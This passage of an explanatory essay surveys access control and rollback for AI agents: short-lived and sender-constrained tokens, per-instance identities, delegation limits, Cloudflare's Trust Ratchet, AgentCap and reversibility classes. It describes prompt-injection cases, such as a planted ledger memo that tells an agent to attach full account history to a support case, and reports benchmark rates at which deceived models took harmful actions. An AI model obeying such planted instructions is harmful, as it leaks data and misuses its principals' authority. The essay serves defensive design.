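Counting on that delay elsewhere would be unwise. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes five days in May 2026 when attackers found AWS keys on a decoy set up to look like AI infrastructure. They tested most of the collected keys in under 90 seconds.

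Artis uses a much larger figure to argue for short lifetimes. A company runs 100 agents on two-minute tasks and gives them fifteen-minute tokens, so each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends. Artis calculates that 1,000 cycles a day add up to 21,666 agent-hours in which a stolen token would still work (100 × 1,000 × 13 minutes). But an agent that never pauses can finish only 720 two-minute tasks in a day, which lowers the total to at most 15,600 hours. If Artis meant 1,000 tasks for all the agents together, the total is about 217 hours.

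Even a correct total would be a poor measure of danger. Suppose the company gave each agent one permanent key. A hundred keys would be valid for a total of at most 2,400 hours a day, so by this measure they would look several times safer than fifteen-minute tokens. The total counts overlapping tokens separately but ignores how long a stolen copy keeps working, and limiting that time is the main reason to use tokens that expire. It also gives the same weight to a token that can read the lunch menu and one that can delete the customer database.

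### Tokens that work only for their holder

All these calculations assume a bearer token. Someone who finds a sender-constrained token can't use it without its secret key, however soon after the leak they try.

Fisher and Galluzzo recommend Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). The agent's software creates a private key and a public key, then sends the public key to the issuer with its request for a token. The issuer puts a fingerprint of that key in the token. For every later request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the address it is calling, the type of request and the time. The server checks that the signature matches the fingerprint in the token. The private key never travels over the network, and a thief who copies the signed statement can't use it for a different request.

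Google Cloud can instead bind an agent's identity token to a certificate, so the token works only over an encrypted connection in which the agent has proved that it holds the certificate's private key. This binding is optional, and Google's ordinary service account tokens are bearer tokens.

Checking that a ticket is being used by its rightful holder is about as old as the expiring ticket. A Kerberos ticket came with a temporary key, and the user's computer had to encrypt the current time with that key to pass the check.

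Sender-constrained tokens therefore help most in the first minutes after a leak, when short lifetimes offer the least protection. They also suit the way agents lose credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo note that tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. A log that records a request would usually contain the token but not the private key. The protection fails if a developer saves the key in the same file as the token, or if an intruder controls the machine and can have the agent's own software sign requests.

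Prompt injection gets past it completely, because the deceived agent uses its own token and signs with its own key.

### Damage within minutes

Some critics think expiry doesn't address the main risk with agents. In Oso's *Least Privilege Manifesto*, Graham Neray, who heads the company and sells permission software, dismisses short-lived permissions as "still thinking like it's 2015". He worries about how fast an agent works while it holds its permissions, and argues that it can do more damage in ten minutes than a person can in a year.

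Attackers can also act before a short-lived credential expires. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that researchers at the security company Sysdig observed in November 2025. The intruder had administrator access to an AWS environment eight minutes after getting in, while the shortest AWS role session lasts fifteen minutes. An administrator can usually create new accounts and keys, so the expiry of the first credential hardly matters after that point.

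Neray is right about this threat, and no practical token lifetime would fix it. An agent has to hold its token long enough to do its work, and a harmful action may take no longer than a useful one. Limited permissions and automatic rate limits have to contain the damage during that time. But Neray's remedy, cutting each agent's permissions down to what it uses, leaves a different gap. A tightly limited key that leaked in 2022 still gives access to everything its owner needed it for. Short lifetimes and narrow permissions deal with different thefts, and using both has very little downside.

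Expiry is less effective against an intruder who controls the machine where the agent runs. AWS services that run customers' programs supply temporary credentials and automatically replace them before they expire. The intruder can collect each new set, so even a fifteen-minute lifetime doesn't limit their access while they control the machine.

Rivest saw that a compromised key was a separate problem that reissuing certificates wouldn't solve. He proposed a network of agencies that would collect reports of stolen keys. A key's owner would have to show a recent "certificate of health" stating that no agency had received such a report. Like any kind of revocation, this works only after somebody notices the theft.

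Short lifetimes do make the intruder's job somewhat harder. The intruder has to stay on the machine or keep coming back, and each visit gives the company another chance to notice. When the company wipes the machine, the access ends within one token lifetime, whereas a copied permanent key would keep working from anywhere. Artis's cap on renewals limits how long the access can last even if nobody notices the intruder. For example, with five-minute tokens and at most eleven renewals, an instance has to stop after an hour, and so does anyone using its identity. The cap is of little use if the intruder can start a new instance.

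Fresh attestation at each renewal can catch an intruder who has replaced the agent's code, but not one who uses prompt injection, which leaves that code unchanged.

### Where the first credential comes from

Every short-lived credential depends on some earlier proof of identity. If that proof is a permanent key in a file, a thief will go after the file. On Google Cloud, for instance, a program can sign its own one-hour tokens with a service account key. Anyone who copies the key can keep making tokens for as long as the key works, so the one-hour lifetime protects the company much less than it appears to.

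An agent that acts for a person can have a similar weakness. Google's access tokens for users last an hour, but the agent gets new ones with a refresh token, which often stays valid until the user withdraws permission. Google reduces the risk by tying each refresh token to one application, so a thief also needs the application's credentials.

Attestation comes closest to solving this. A machine can first prove its identity to SPIRE with a signed identity document from AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure, or with a certificate whose key is held in a security chip, so no developer has to paste in a secret. The company has to trust the cloud provider or the chip maker, but it already trusts the provider if its agents run on that provider's machines.

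For machines that can't prove their identity in this way, SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes a join token. An administrator generates one on the server and enters it when starting SPIRE's software on the new machine. The server checks the token and gives the machine an identity, which it then replaces regularly. The token is still a secret that somebody has to carry from one machine to another, but it expires after ten minutes by default, which leaves a thief little time to use it.

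### Long tasks and failed issuers

Some work takes longer than a token lasts. An agent that rebuilds a company's cloud servers may need forty minutes, and a five-minute token will expire long before then. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* warns that such credentials don't refresh automatically, so the developer has to arrange renewal. If the developer forgets, the agent may stop with half the servers rebuilt, which can be worse than not starting.

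The company could issue a token for the full forty minutes, which is simple and avoids the risk of a failed renewal. Renewing a short token takes more work but lets the broker refuse every few minutes, for instance if somebody has cancelled the task. For a job that is dangerous to interrupt, the longer token may well be better, especially if it is sender-constrained. Following Rivest's rule, the server that deletes databases could also require a token less than a minute old, while the one that lists them could accept a token issued an hour ago.

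Renewal also makes every agent depend on the broker. Unmitigated Risk calls the service that issues agents' credentials critical infrastructure, and an outage there would stop agents whose own systems are working. How soon they stop depends on the token's lifetime. If agents renew halfway through it, a one-hour token has at least 30 minutes left when the broker fails, and a five-minute token has at least two and a half. New instances can't start until the broker is back.

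The volume of requests should be easier to handle. By default, SPIRE accepts up to 500 requests for new tokens a second from a single network address, enough to renew 75,000 five-minute tokens halfway through their lives.

The usual protection against an outage is a second issuer. AWS runs separate regional services for issuing temporary credentials and advises customers to switch regions if one is unreachable. The switch isn't always automatic, because a program that builds its own requests has to choose the new address itself. If its tokens last five minutes, it has to switch before they expire, which is likely to be before anyone has read the alert.

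## A separate identity and permissions for each instance

Suppose a company runs 100 instances of its agents on one API key. Sixty match invoices, thirty answer customers' questions and ten issue refunds. The key has to permit all three jobs, so someone who steals it from an invoice instance can also issue refunds. The log lists every request under one name. If an instance starts sending customer records to a stranger, the company can cut it off only by revoking the key, which stops the other 99 too.

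If each instance has its own credentials, someone who steals those of an instance that handles invoices can read only the invoice and order databases. The log shows which instance opened a record and when, for example instance 37 at 10:14. An administrator can cut off that instance while the rest keep working.

A company that separates only identities or only permissions gets part of the benefit. If all 100 instances have their own credentials but each can still issue refunds, the company can trace actions to one instance and revoke its access alone, but a stolen credential can do as much damage as before. If the 30 customer-service instances share one key with narrow permissions, a thief can't use it to issue refunds, but the company can't tell which instance leaked a record.

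Many tools still don't support a separate identity or separate permissions for each instance. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, which found that 53% relied on permanent API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

### From a new instance to a checked request

The company starts instance 37 to match yesterday's invoices for Dana, the clerk who pays suppliers. The platform confirms the new instance's identity through attestation, and the instance gets a short-lived SPIFFE certificate or token containing its name. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody has to enrol the instances one by one. Copies of the same agent may receive the same SPIFFE name with different keys, so the next token should include an identifier for the instance.

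Instance 37 presents this identity to the credential broker and asks for a token for its task. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is a standard for trading one token for another that covers both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only Dana, so the database server can't distinguish the agent's requests from her own. With delegation, the token also names instance 37 as the actor using Dana's authority.

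Delegation is better for an investigator, but companies don't yet all record it the same way. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format with separate fields for the registered application, the person who authorised the work and the actor doing it. Until issuers agree on such a format, one company's server may not be able to read another's delegation records.

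The token also has to identify the task. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) defines task-based access control as giving each task a list of tools and the operations permitted on each tool. The permissions begin and end with the task. Instance 37 may read the invoice and order databases, and a gateway in front of them refuses everything else, including changes that Dana could make herself.

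The gateway can control sensitive actions only if the agent has no other way to perform them. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, placed a gateway on a separate machine and connected two agent products to it. When the products' built-in shell, file and web tools stayed switched on, the model used those for the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request. For services that accept only permanent keys, the agent refers to a key by name and Kodathala's gateway supplies the real one after approving the call, so there is no key on the agent's machine for an intruder to steal.

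### When one agent passes work to another

Agents often split a job among other agents, and each handover can give someone access they shouldn't have. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes the classic example, an incident at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, could write to certain system files, and users could tell it where to save debugging output.

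University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describe the attack. The compiler has permission to write to the billing file because it records each customer's computing use there. A user without access to that file names it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, and the output overwrites the billing data.

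The compiler was using its own authority for a job that should have depended on the user's. The incident convinced Hardy that systems needed capabilities, which are unforgeable objects that both identify a resource and give permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. The user has none for the billing file, so the attack would fail.

An agent that can read every salary is in the same position as the compiler when an intern asks it to summarise the payroll. A token that names both the intern and the agent helps, because the server can allow only what both are permitted to do. Kodathala points out that this doesn't help when hidden instructions reach an agent working for somebody who has the necessary access. If the finance director's agent reads a document containing such instructions, the token doesn't protect the salaries, because the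 director and the agent are both allowed to see them.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving a sub-agent only the tools and data it needs for its own part of the work, instead of everything its parent can reach. Suresh and Gao (2026) built and tested AgentCap, an authorization system in which an agent can pass on a token only for the same action and resource. The new token can't last longer or allow more calls than the old one. It must also allow fewer further handovers, so every chain eventually ends.

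*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a more general rule. A sub-agent gets only the permissions that its parent and its own role share, and every prohibition that applies to either. If the parent may read and change ledgers A and B, and the sub-agent's role may only read ledgers B and C, the sub-agent can only read ledger B. Muruaga proves that when a system follows this rule and keeps a running total of the risk already taken, an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can't reach more than its parent could. That reach can stay the same at every step, so a company that gives every role full access gains nothing from the proof.

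Software can apply such rules only if it can work out which of two permissions is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this requires an ordering of scopes, which depends on the field. Permission to read ledger B is plainly narrower than permission to read all ledgers, but it is much less obvious whether "handle complaints" is narrower than "read support tickets".

With OAuth, a broker can issue a narrower token at each handover, but Muruaga observes that token exchange records the chain of actors without working out how much access each handover should remove. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for a new agent identity protocol, adds that the holder of an OAuth token can't narrow it without going back to a central server.

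Delegation chains also have to start from something trustworthy. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. Revocation gets harder when two agents share a helper. If a finance agent and a legal agent both use a translation agent, cancelling the finance agent's delegation shouldn't stop the legal work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that removes a single link, so the shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path remains.

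### Cloudflare's reconciliation agent

In August 2026 Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, published a design that combines most of these parts. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a finance agent that runs a nightly job. The agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two company ledgers and posts a summary to a messaging channel. It can also open a support case with the processor for certain exceptions.

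Someone at the company first writes a task template listing these permissions. Each night, before the agent runs, the system checks the template against the permissions of the agent service, the permissions of whoever set up the schedule, and any rules from the data's owners. The agent's ceiling, the most it can do during the task, includes only what all of these allow and lasts ten minutes. The broker then swaps the service's broad identity for a credential within that ceiling, bound to a key that the model never receives.

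The agent fetches the processor's report. Company policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) withholds it from the model. The system then removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk. The harness stops any work that relied on the old permissions, and the network closes the affected connections. The harness releases the report only after every component confirms the change, so the report stays blocked if one doesn't respond. Cloudflare calls this the Trust Ratchet, because permissions can only shrink during a task.

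The agent then reads the ledgers. An attacker has planted a memo in one of them, with a request to attach the full account history to a support case "for audit". The agent tries to do so, but the harness blocks it, and the network separately blocks a direct connection to the same destination. A fixed list of permissions would have allowed the attachment, since the template includes support cases.

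The finance channel stays open, so the design also limits what can go there. The summary has a fixed form with a status and some totals, and no free-text field where the model could write account details. The system sets the recipient. Silverlock accepts that data could still leak if an attacker controlled the approved channel, if the form allowed too much, or if the agent found a route that the harness and network don't cover.

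The ratchet causes a problem even in this example, because the agent loses access to the support desk as soon as it fetches the report, before it has compared anything. If it then finds a genuine exception in the ledgers, it can't open the case that the permission was for. The company has to authorise a new task, and if that task includes protected data, the task starts under the same restrictions unless an authorised step lowers the data's classification. This is probably acceptable for a nightly report, but it would be more of a nuisance for an agent whose main job is to look into exceptions.

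The model also assumes that each task runs under one person's authority. Suppose an agent serves a team channel where Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. It summarises a document for Alice, and then Bob asks about the summary. The agent can either leak Alice's data or restrict itself to what both may see, which makes it less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete solution. One possible approach is to label every item with the permissions the agent used to obtain it and check those labels before each answer.

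### Permission for one call, or a person's signature

AgentCap gives the agent a new token for each tool call, a smaller unit than in Cloudflare's design. In Suresh and Gao's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must already hold a valid permission to check the balance, and the payment must be for a listed purpose.

The system also checks where the recipient's name came from. The payment can go ahead if the name is in the user's instruction, but it fails if the name appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction note the agent read. Cloudflare's ratchet responds to what the agent has read, whereas this check tests whether trusted material supports the details of the next action, so a company could sensibly use both.

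AgentCap also restricts agents that behave suspiciously. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call cuts the score by 30%. After two such calls, the agent loses permission to change anything. After the third, which lowers the score to 0.274, the system revokes all the agent's permissions and isolates it.

In Ganesan's design, Dana would receive a plain-language description of what an agent may do, at which services and until when, and would sign it with the passkey on her phone. The agent's keys stay in secure hardware, with a separate key for each service. Every signed request includes a counter that must go up, so if somebody copies the credential, the counts soon conflict and the service revokes it. For risky actions, Dana approves the exact request on her phone. This gives the service good evidence of who authorised what, while the other two designs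 rely on the company's own records for that. Ganesan hasn't built a full version yet, and Silverlock reports no tests of Cloudflare's model, so AgentCap is the only one of the three with measurements.

Systems also differ in whether all the agents on a task share one set of limits. Cloudflare applies the ceiling and the ratchet to everything working on the task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, which derives a ceiling for the whole task from trusted input and then gives each agent its own permissions below it. CapScope's approach is closer to separate permissions for each instance and should contain a compromised sub-agent better.

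### Attack success, task success and delay

A deceived model does no harm through a tool if the server refuses its request. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) distinguished whether a model was deceived from whether the server allowed the resulting request. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, each containing planted instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request, then submitted that same request separately with a broad token and with tokens limited to the task, so that variation between model runs could not affect the comparison.

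With the broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model, and with the task-limited tokens none did. That zero was almost guaranteed, because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the permissions the researchers had written for that task, and any working check would refuse such an action. The models were often deceived, choosing a forbidden action in 2,054 of about 6,400 decisions. The servers refused no permitted request. After a refusal, one model carried on safely in about 54% of cases and another in all of them, although the test didn't establish whether they finished the user's task correctly. Making the tokens sender-constrained as well didn't reduce harm further, because nobody was stealing tokens in this part of the test.

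The table shows several groups' results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted attacks.

| Test | Attack success, without and with the system | Effect on users' tasks | Delay from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Gao, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, then 0% | 75.7% complete under attack, then 75.0% | Under 0.2 milliseconds |
| Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o | 45.6%, then 5.1% | 73.6% complete under attack, then 74.9% | Under 0.2 milliseconds |
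| Muruaga, data theft with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75–100%, then 0% | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points fewer complete, measured with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of checks |
| Kodathala, banking tasks only | The system blocked all seven harmful calls | One legitimate payment blocked | At most 0.03 milliseconds |
| Hagverdiyev, six tasks | 11 of 24 runs, then 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 runs complete, then 6 of 24 | Not measured separately |

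With the restrictions in place, GPT-5.4's success rate barely fell under attack, but it fell by 7.2 percentage points on tasks with no attack. The second figure is a fairer measure of how much the restrictions hinder an ordinary user, because under attack the system also saves some tasks that planted instructions would have derailed. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so small differences in their figures are weak evidence.

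Muruaga's test is the harder one for a permission system because it inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate step, without having to fool the model. An attack success rate of zero in this test therefore doesn't depend on the model's resistance, which varies a lot. Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models, and the models with complete results refused between 38% and 100% of them, with the most expensive model refusing half.

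The delays are tiny compared with the second or so that a model may take to begin its answer, though they mostly exclude network time. When Hagverdiyev sent each decision to a separate policy program on the same computer, a typical request took 14 to 24 milliseconds instead of about two, which would still rarely bother anyone.

In a smaller test, Suresh and Gao gave an agent a token limited only in lifetime and number of calls. The system let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. In the same scenario, AgentCap let the agent complete the legitimate work and blocked all three malicious calls.

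Most of this evidence concerns permissions, and none of these experiments measured whether separate identities help an investigator trace an action faster or let an administrator stop an agent sooner. The closest result is that AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated access or reuse it in an unrelated session. The argument that separate identities improve logs and make revocation more precise is based on fairly straightforward reasoning, not on experiments.

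### Permitted actions that do harm

A refund agent needs permission to issue refunds, and that permission also lets it refund the wrong person. In Muruaga's AgentDojo test, 18 attacks got past the system. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, and 12 of those 14 created calendar events. On InjecAgent, another collection of attacks, the system stopped every attempt to steal data, but 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action worked.

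Checking the details of an action catches some of these. AgentCap would refuse a refund if the recipient's name came only from a customer's email. But some legitimate details also arrive that way, such as a new supplier's bank account on its first invoice. The payment that Kodathala's gateway wrongly blocked was a first payment to a new recipient.

Two permissions that are harmless on their own, such as reading confidential files and sending email, can also do harm in combination. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Muruaga's system records the agent's actions and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Longer sequences, such as copying a file somewhere harmless before sending it, need their own rules.

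The list of forbidden pairs has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The record also covers only one session, so it doesn't stop an attacker who gets one session to read the file and another to send it. Short-lived instances make this gap worse because each one starts with an empty record. Cloudflare's rule that restrictions on protected data carry over to the next task partly addresses this.

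Banning combinations of permissions in advance can block legitimate work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 office tasks in a fictional company. In three departments, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of permissions, weighted by risk, and blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair and were blocked only because the department held both. Refusing only when an agent tries to use the second permission would avoid most of these blocks. Noyan didn't test that approach, but Muruaga's system does something similar.

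### Who writes the templates

All these systems depend on a list of what each task needs. Silverlock argues that maintaining these lists is manageable because a company needs one template for each type of task, however many times the task runs. The company can then use the logs to find permissions nobody uses and refusals that coincide with failed work. A person has to approve each change to a template, since an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

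Mistakes are easy to make even in a short list of permissions. Suresh and Gao wrote a customer-service policy with eight permissions. Their checking software showed that no agent could ever obtain the permission to delete a customer, because the policy required another permission first and also forbade holding the two together.

An AI model could write the list instead. Noyan trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task required. Compared with an agent that held every permission, basing permissions on an employee's department removed 27.9% of risk-weighted access. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but some of the access removed was needed, and 21% of tasks lacked at least one required permission. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a required permission and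 reach a set level of precision. No version met both conditions. An attacker who can alter the task description can also get the model to grant too many permissions.

Results for Progent, an earlier permission system, suggest that who writes the rules matters at least as much as which software enforces them. Suresh and Gao had GPT-4o generate Progent's rules during each task. In tests without an attack, Progent completed 68% of tasks, against 78% for AgentCap with handwritten rules. Muruaga used handwritten rules for Progent too, and it performed about as well as Muruaga's own system. The two comparisons used different models, so this evidence is only suggestive, but handwritten templates look like the better choice for routine work, though they don't help with requests that nobody foresaw.

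### Thousands of identities and one model

Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Giving each instance its own identity will raise that ratio quickly. A company that starts 1,000 instances a day will create 365,000 identities a year.

There are too many identities to review by hand, so staff review the templates the broker uses to create them. Each identity expires, but the log has to be kept because an investigator may ask about an instance months after it ended. The log therefore needs to record the person, the task and the template along with the instance's name. An old template that nobody owns is a bigger danger than a large number of expired identities, since it can keep producing new instances with access that no one has checked.

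Instances of one model can make the same mistake even when each has its own identity. A false invoice that fools one may fool the rest, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that their agreement can then be mistaken for independent confirmation.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how much copies of a model share their mistakes. They had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between the errors of any two copies was 0.70, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. For N agents with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). By this formula, the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 100 copies would also be worth about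 1.4.

Using different models helped, but the correlation between models from different families was still 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. These were small models answering questions that invite common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the overlap, and the test didn't involve attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models whose programs also failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

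Losses within each instance's limit can therefore add up to a large total. If each of the ten refund instances may pay out £500 an hour, a trick that works on all of them can cost the company £5,000 an hour without any instance exceeding its permissions. The company also needs a combined limit for all instances of a template and a way to stop them all at once, as revoking the old shared key would have done.

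## Undoing what an agent did

Permissions and spending limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but some wrong actions will still get through, and somebody will have to repair them. Database designers worked out the main methods of rollback decades before AI agents existed.

Suppose one of the company's refund instances handles a customer's complaint about a broken kettle. It adds a line to a shared complaints file and changes the order's status in the database from "delivered" to "refunded". It then sends £80 through a payment company to the card on the order and emails a confirmation. An hour later, a supervisor notices that the agent opened the wrong order, so the money and the email went to another customer with the same surname. How much of this the company can reverse depends on the method it uses.

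### Three ways to reverse an action

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes the usual way to abort a transaction, which is to restore the old values from a log. This works until the transaction commits, which makes its changes permanent. Until then, most databases stop other programs from reading the new values. Otherwise, aborting one transaction could force the database to abort every transaction that had relied on its data, and then every transaction that had relied on those.

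Aborting is the cleanest method, but it has to happen before the action takes effect. The agent could leave the database transaction open and edit a draft of the complaints file. The payment company and the mail server aren't part of that transaction, so the refund and the email would have to wait in a queue. Everything would be on hold until somebody had checked the work. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) point out in *SAGAS* that long transactions hold on to database resources and delay the shorter transactions that make up most of the traffic. If the supervisor takes an hour to check, other staff may be unable to use that order during that time.

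Restoring a saved copy, or snapshot, can undo a change after it has taken effect. It brings back the old complaints file and the old order status, but restoring the whole database also returns every other row to its earlier value. The customer still has the £80 refund and the email, and the restore may erase the company's record of the refund, which would make the accounts wrong.

A company has to prepare for this method before anything goes wrong. Vanlightly's *Remediation* lists four safeguards from databases and file systems: a journal that records each operation before it happens, data stored with its old versions, logs that accept corrections only as new entries, and read-only backups.

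Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a third method, the saga, which splits a long transaction into a series of short ones. Each commits as soon as it finishes, so nobody else has to wait for the whole job. If the series can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to offset the steps already done. According to Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?*, the compensating transactions run in reverse order.

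For the kettle, the company would first email the customer to explain the mistake, then try to collect the £80, set the order back to "delivered" and finally remove the line from the file. The email comes first because a customer who had just read about a refund would probably take an unexplained £80 charge for fraud.

Compensation doesn't have to recreate the past exactly. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns something to a shop. The shop may already have ordered a replacement from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets cash or store credit, whether to cancel the supplier's order and whether to keep the name on the list. Korth and colleagues designed compensation partly for transactions in which the system detected no problem when they committed, but which turned out to be mistakes for outside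 reasons. Many agent errors are similar, in that the agent had permission and every check passed.

| Step | Abort before it takes effect | Restore a saved copy | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | Discard the draft | The old text returns, without anyone's later edits | Remove the added line |
| Database row | Cancel the open transaction | The old value returns, along with old values for every other row in the copy | Set the status back, if nobody has changed it since |
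| Refund | Remove it from the queue | The customer keeps the money, and the company may lose its record of the payment | Try to collect the £80, which may fail |
| Email | Delete it from the outbox | No effect on the customer's copy | Send a correction, though the customer may have read the first message |

None of the methods covers all four steps well once the agent has finished. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore defines rollback as both restoring a checkpoint and compensating for the actions that have already taken effect.

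Sagas also have to survive server crashes. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues observe that many developers can write and test a saga, but few get this part right. If the server fails after the apology email and before the £80 charge, the software needs a record of where it stopped, or it may send the email twice or never collect the money. They recommend durable execution, which runs each step exactly once and ensures that the compensations run even after a failure.

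A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't undo them any better. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that how hard an action is to reverse depends on the action, because no planner can unsend a delivered email. Companies can make reversal easier only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for instance by adding a cancel operation to a tool or leaving the irreversible steps until last. The refund agent already does roughly this, and holding its refund and email for another ten minutes would allow time for a check.

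Zhai and colleagues also work out how far back an agent should go when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. It should return to just before the first hard-to-reverse action that conflicts with the new instructions, and keep the work done before it. In tests with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

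### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A company could use reversibility to decide which actions an agent may take alone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes for this purpose.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify somebody |
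| R2, compensable | A known further action with an acceptable result and a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the action | Never act alone |

An action counts as R1 only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet only the first of these conditions. Any call that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

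The classes are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to an outsider in R4, because deleting it doesn't make the reader forget it. Zhai and colleagues use a similar scheme but class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Each classification fits some emails. A correction repairs most of the harm from a mistaken refund notice, but it doesn't undo the disclosure of a thousand customer records. The class should probably depend on each email's content and recipient, rather than being set once for the whole email tool.

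Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They found that 333 only read information and 203 change something. They classed 115 of those 203 (57%) as irreversible, 39 as hard to recover, 18 as compensable and 31 as exactly restorable.

These are draft labels that they wrote with AI assistance, and their own review only weakly supported them. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 marked the tool as less reversible than the draft did, and six marked it as more reversible. The review wasn't independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches, working from an AI model's suggestions.

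Of the 34 tools in the sample labelled R4, Sufi kept 30 in that class. Of the 31 labelled R1, Sufi kept only one and moved 30 to less reversible classes. An R1 label, which means an action can be undone exactly, therefore deserves more suspicion than an R4 label, which means it can't.

A count of tools also doesn't show how often agents use them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by agents of Anthropic's customers, of which only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, and nearly half of them were for software engineering. The two results are compatible, because an agent may read and edit files all day and send one email at the end. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 10,000 calls would take about 80 irreversible actions.

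Waghmare and Sufi then estimated how often an agent would have to stop and ask for approval if anything in R2 or above required it. They applied the rule to 2,158 recorded runs from two sets of simulated tasks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In the 1,209 runs with no attack, the agent would have asked 1,904 times, which is about 1.6 times per run, or once every four or five tool calls. Of the 770 runs with no attack that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

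A much cruder rule that made the agent ask before any call that writes something would have produced 1,895 requests, so the five classes did not reduce interruptions in this test. Saving a copy first, so that more file edits would count as restorable, removed only one request from the harmless runs.

The system did better on attacks. In 29 runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, and the cruder rule in 18. But all 11 extra cases came from treating a web visit as a possible leak once the agent had read data, since a web request can carry data out. When they treated web visits as ordinary reading, their system's figure fell to 18. On this evidence, the classes are more useful for planning recovery than for reducing approvals.

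### When restoring erases somebody else's work

In a shared system, somebody has often built on an agent's change, or edited something next to it, before the change is undone. Most descriptions of rollback assume that nothing happens in between. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file. An agent edited each file, and in some cases a second writer edited it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four files.

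| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Exact recovery | Exact recovery | Exact recovery |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
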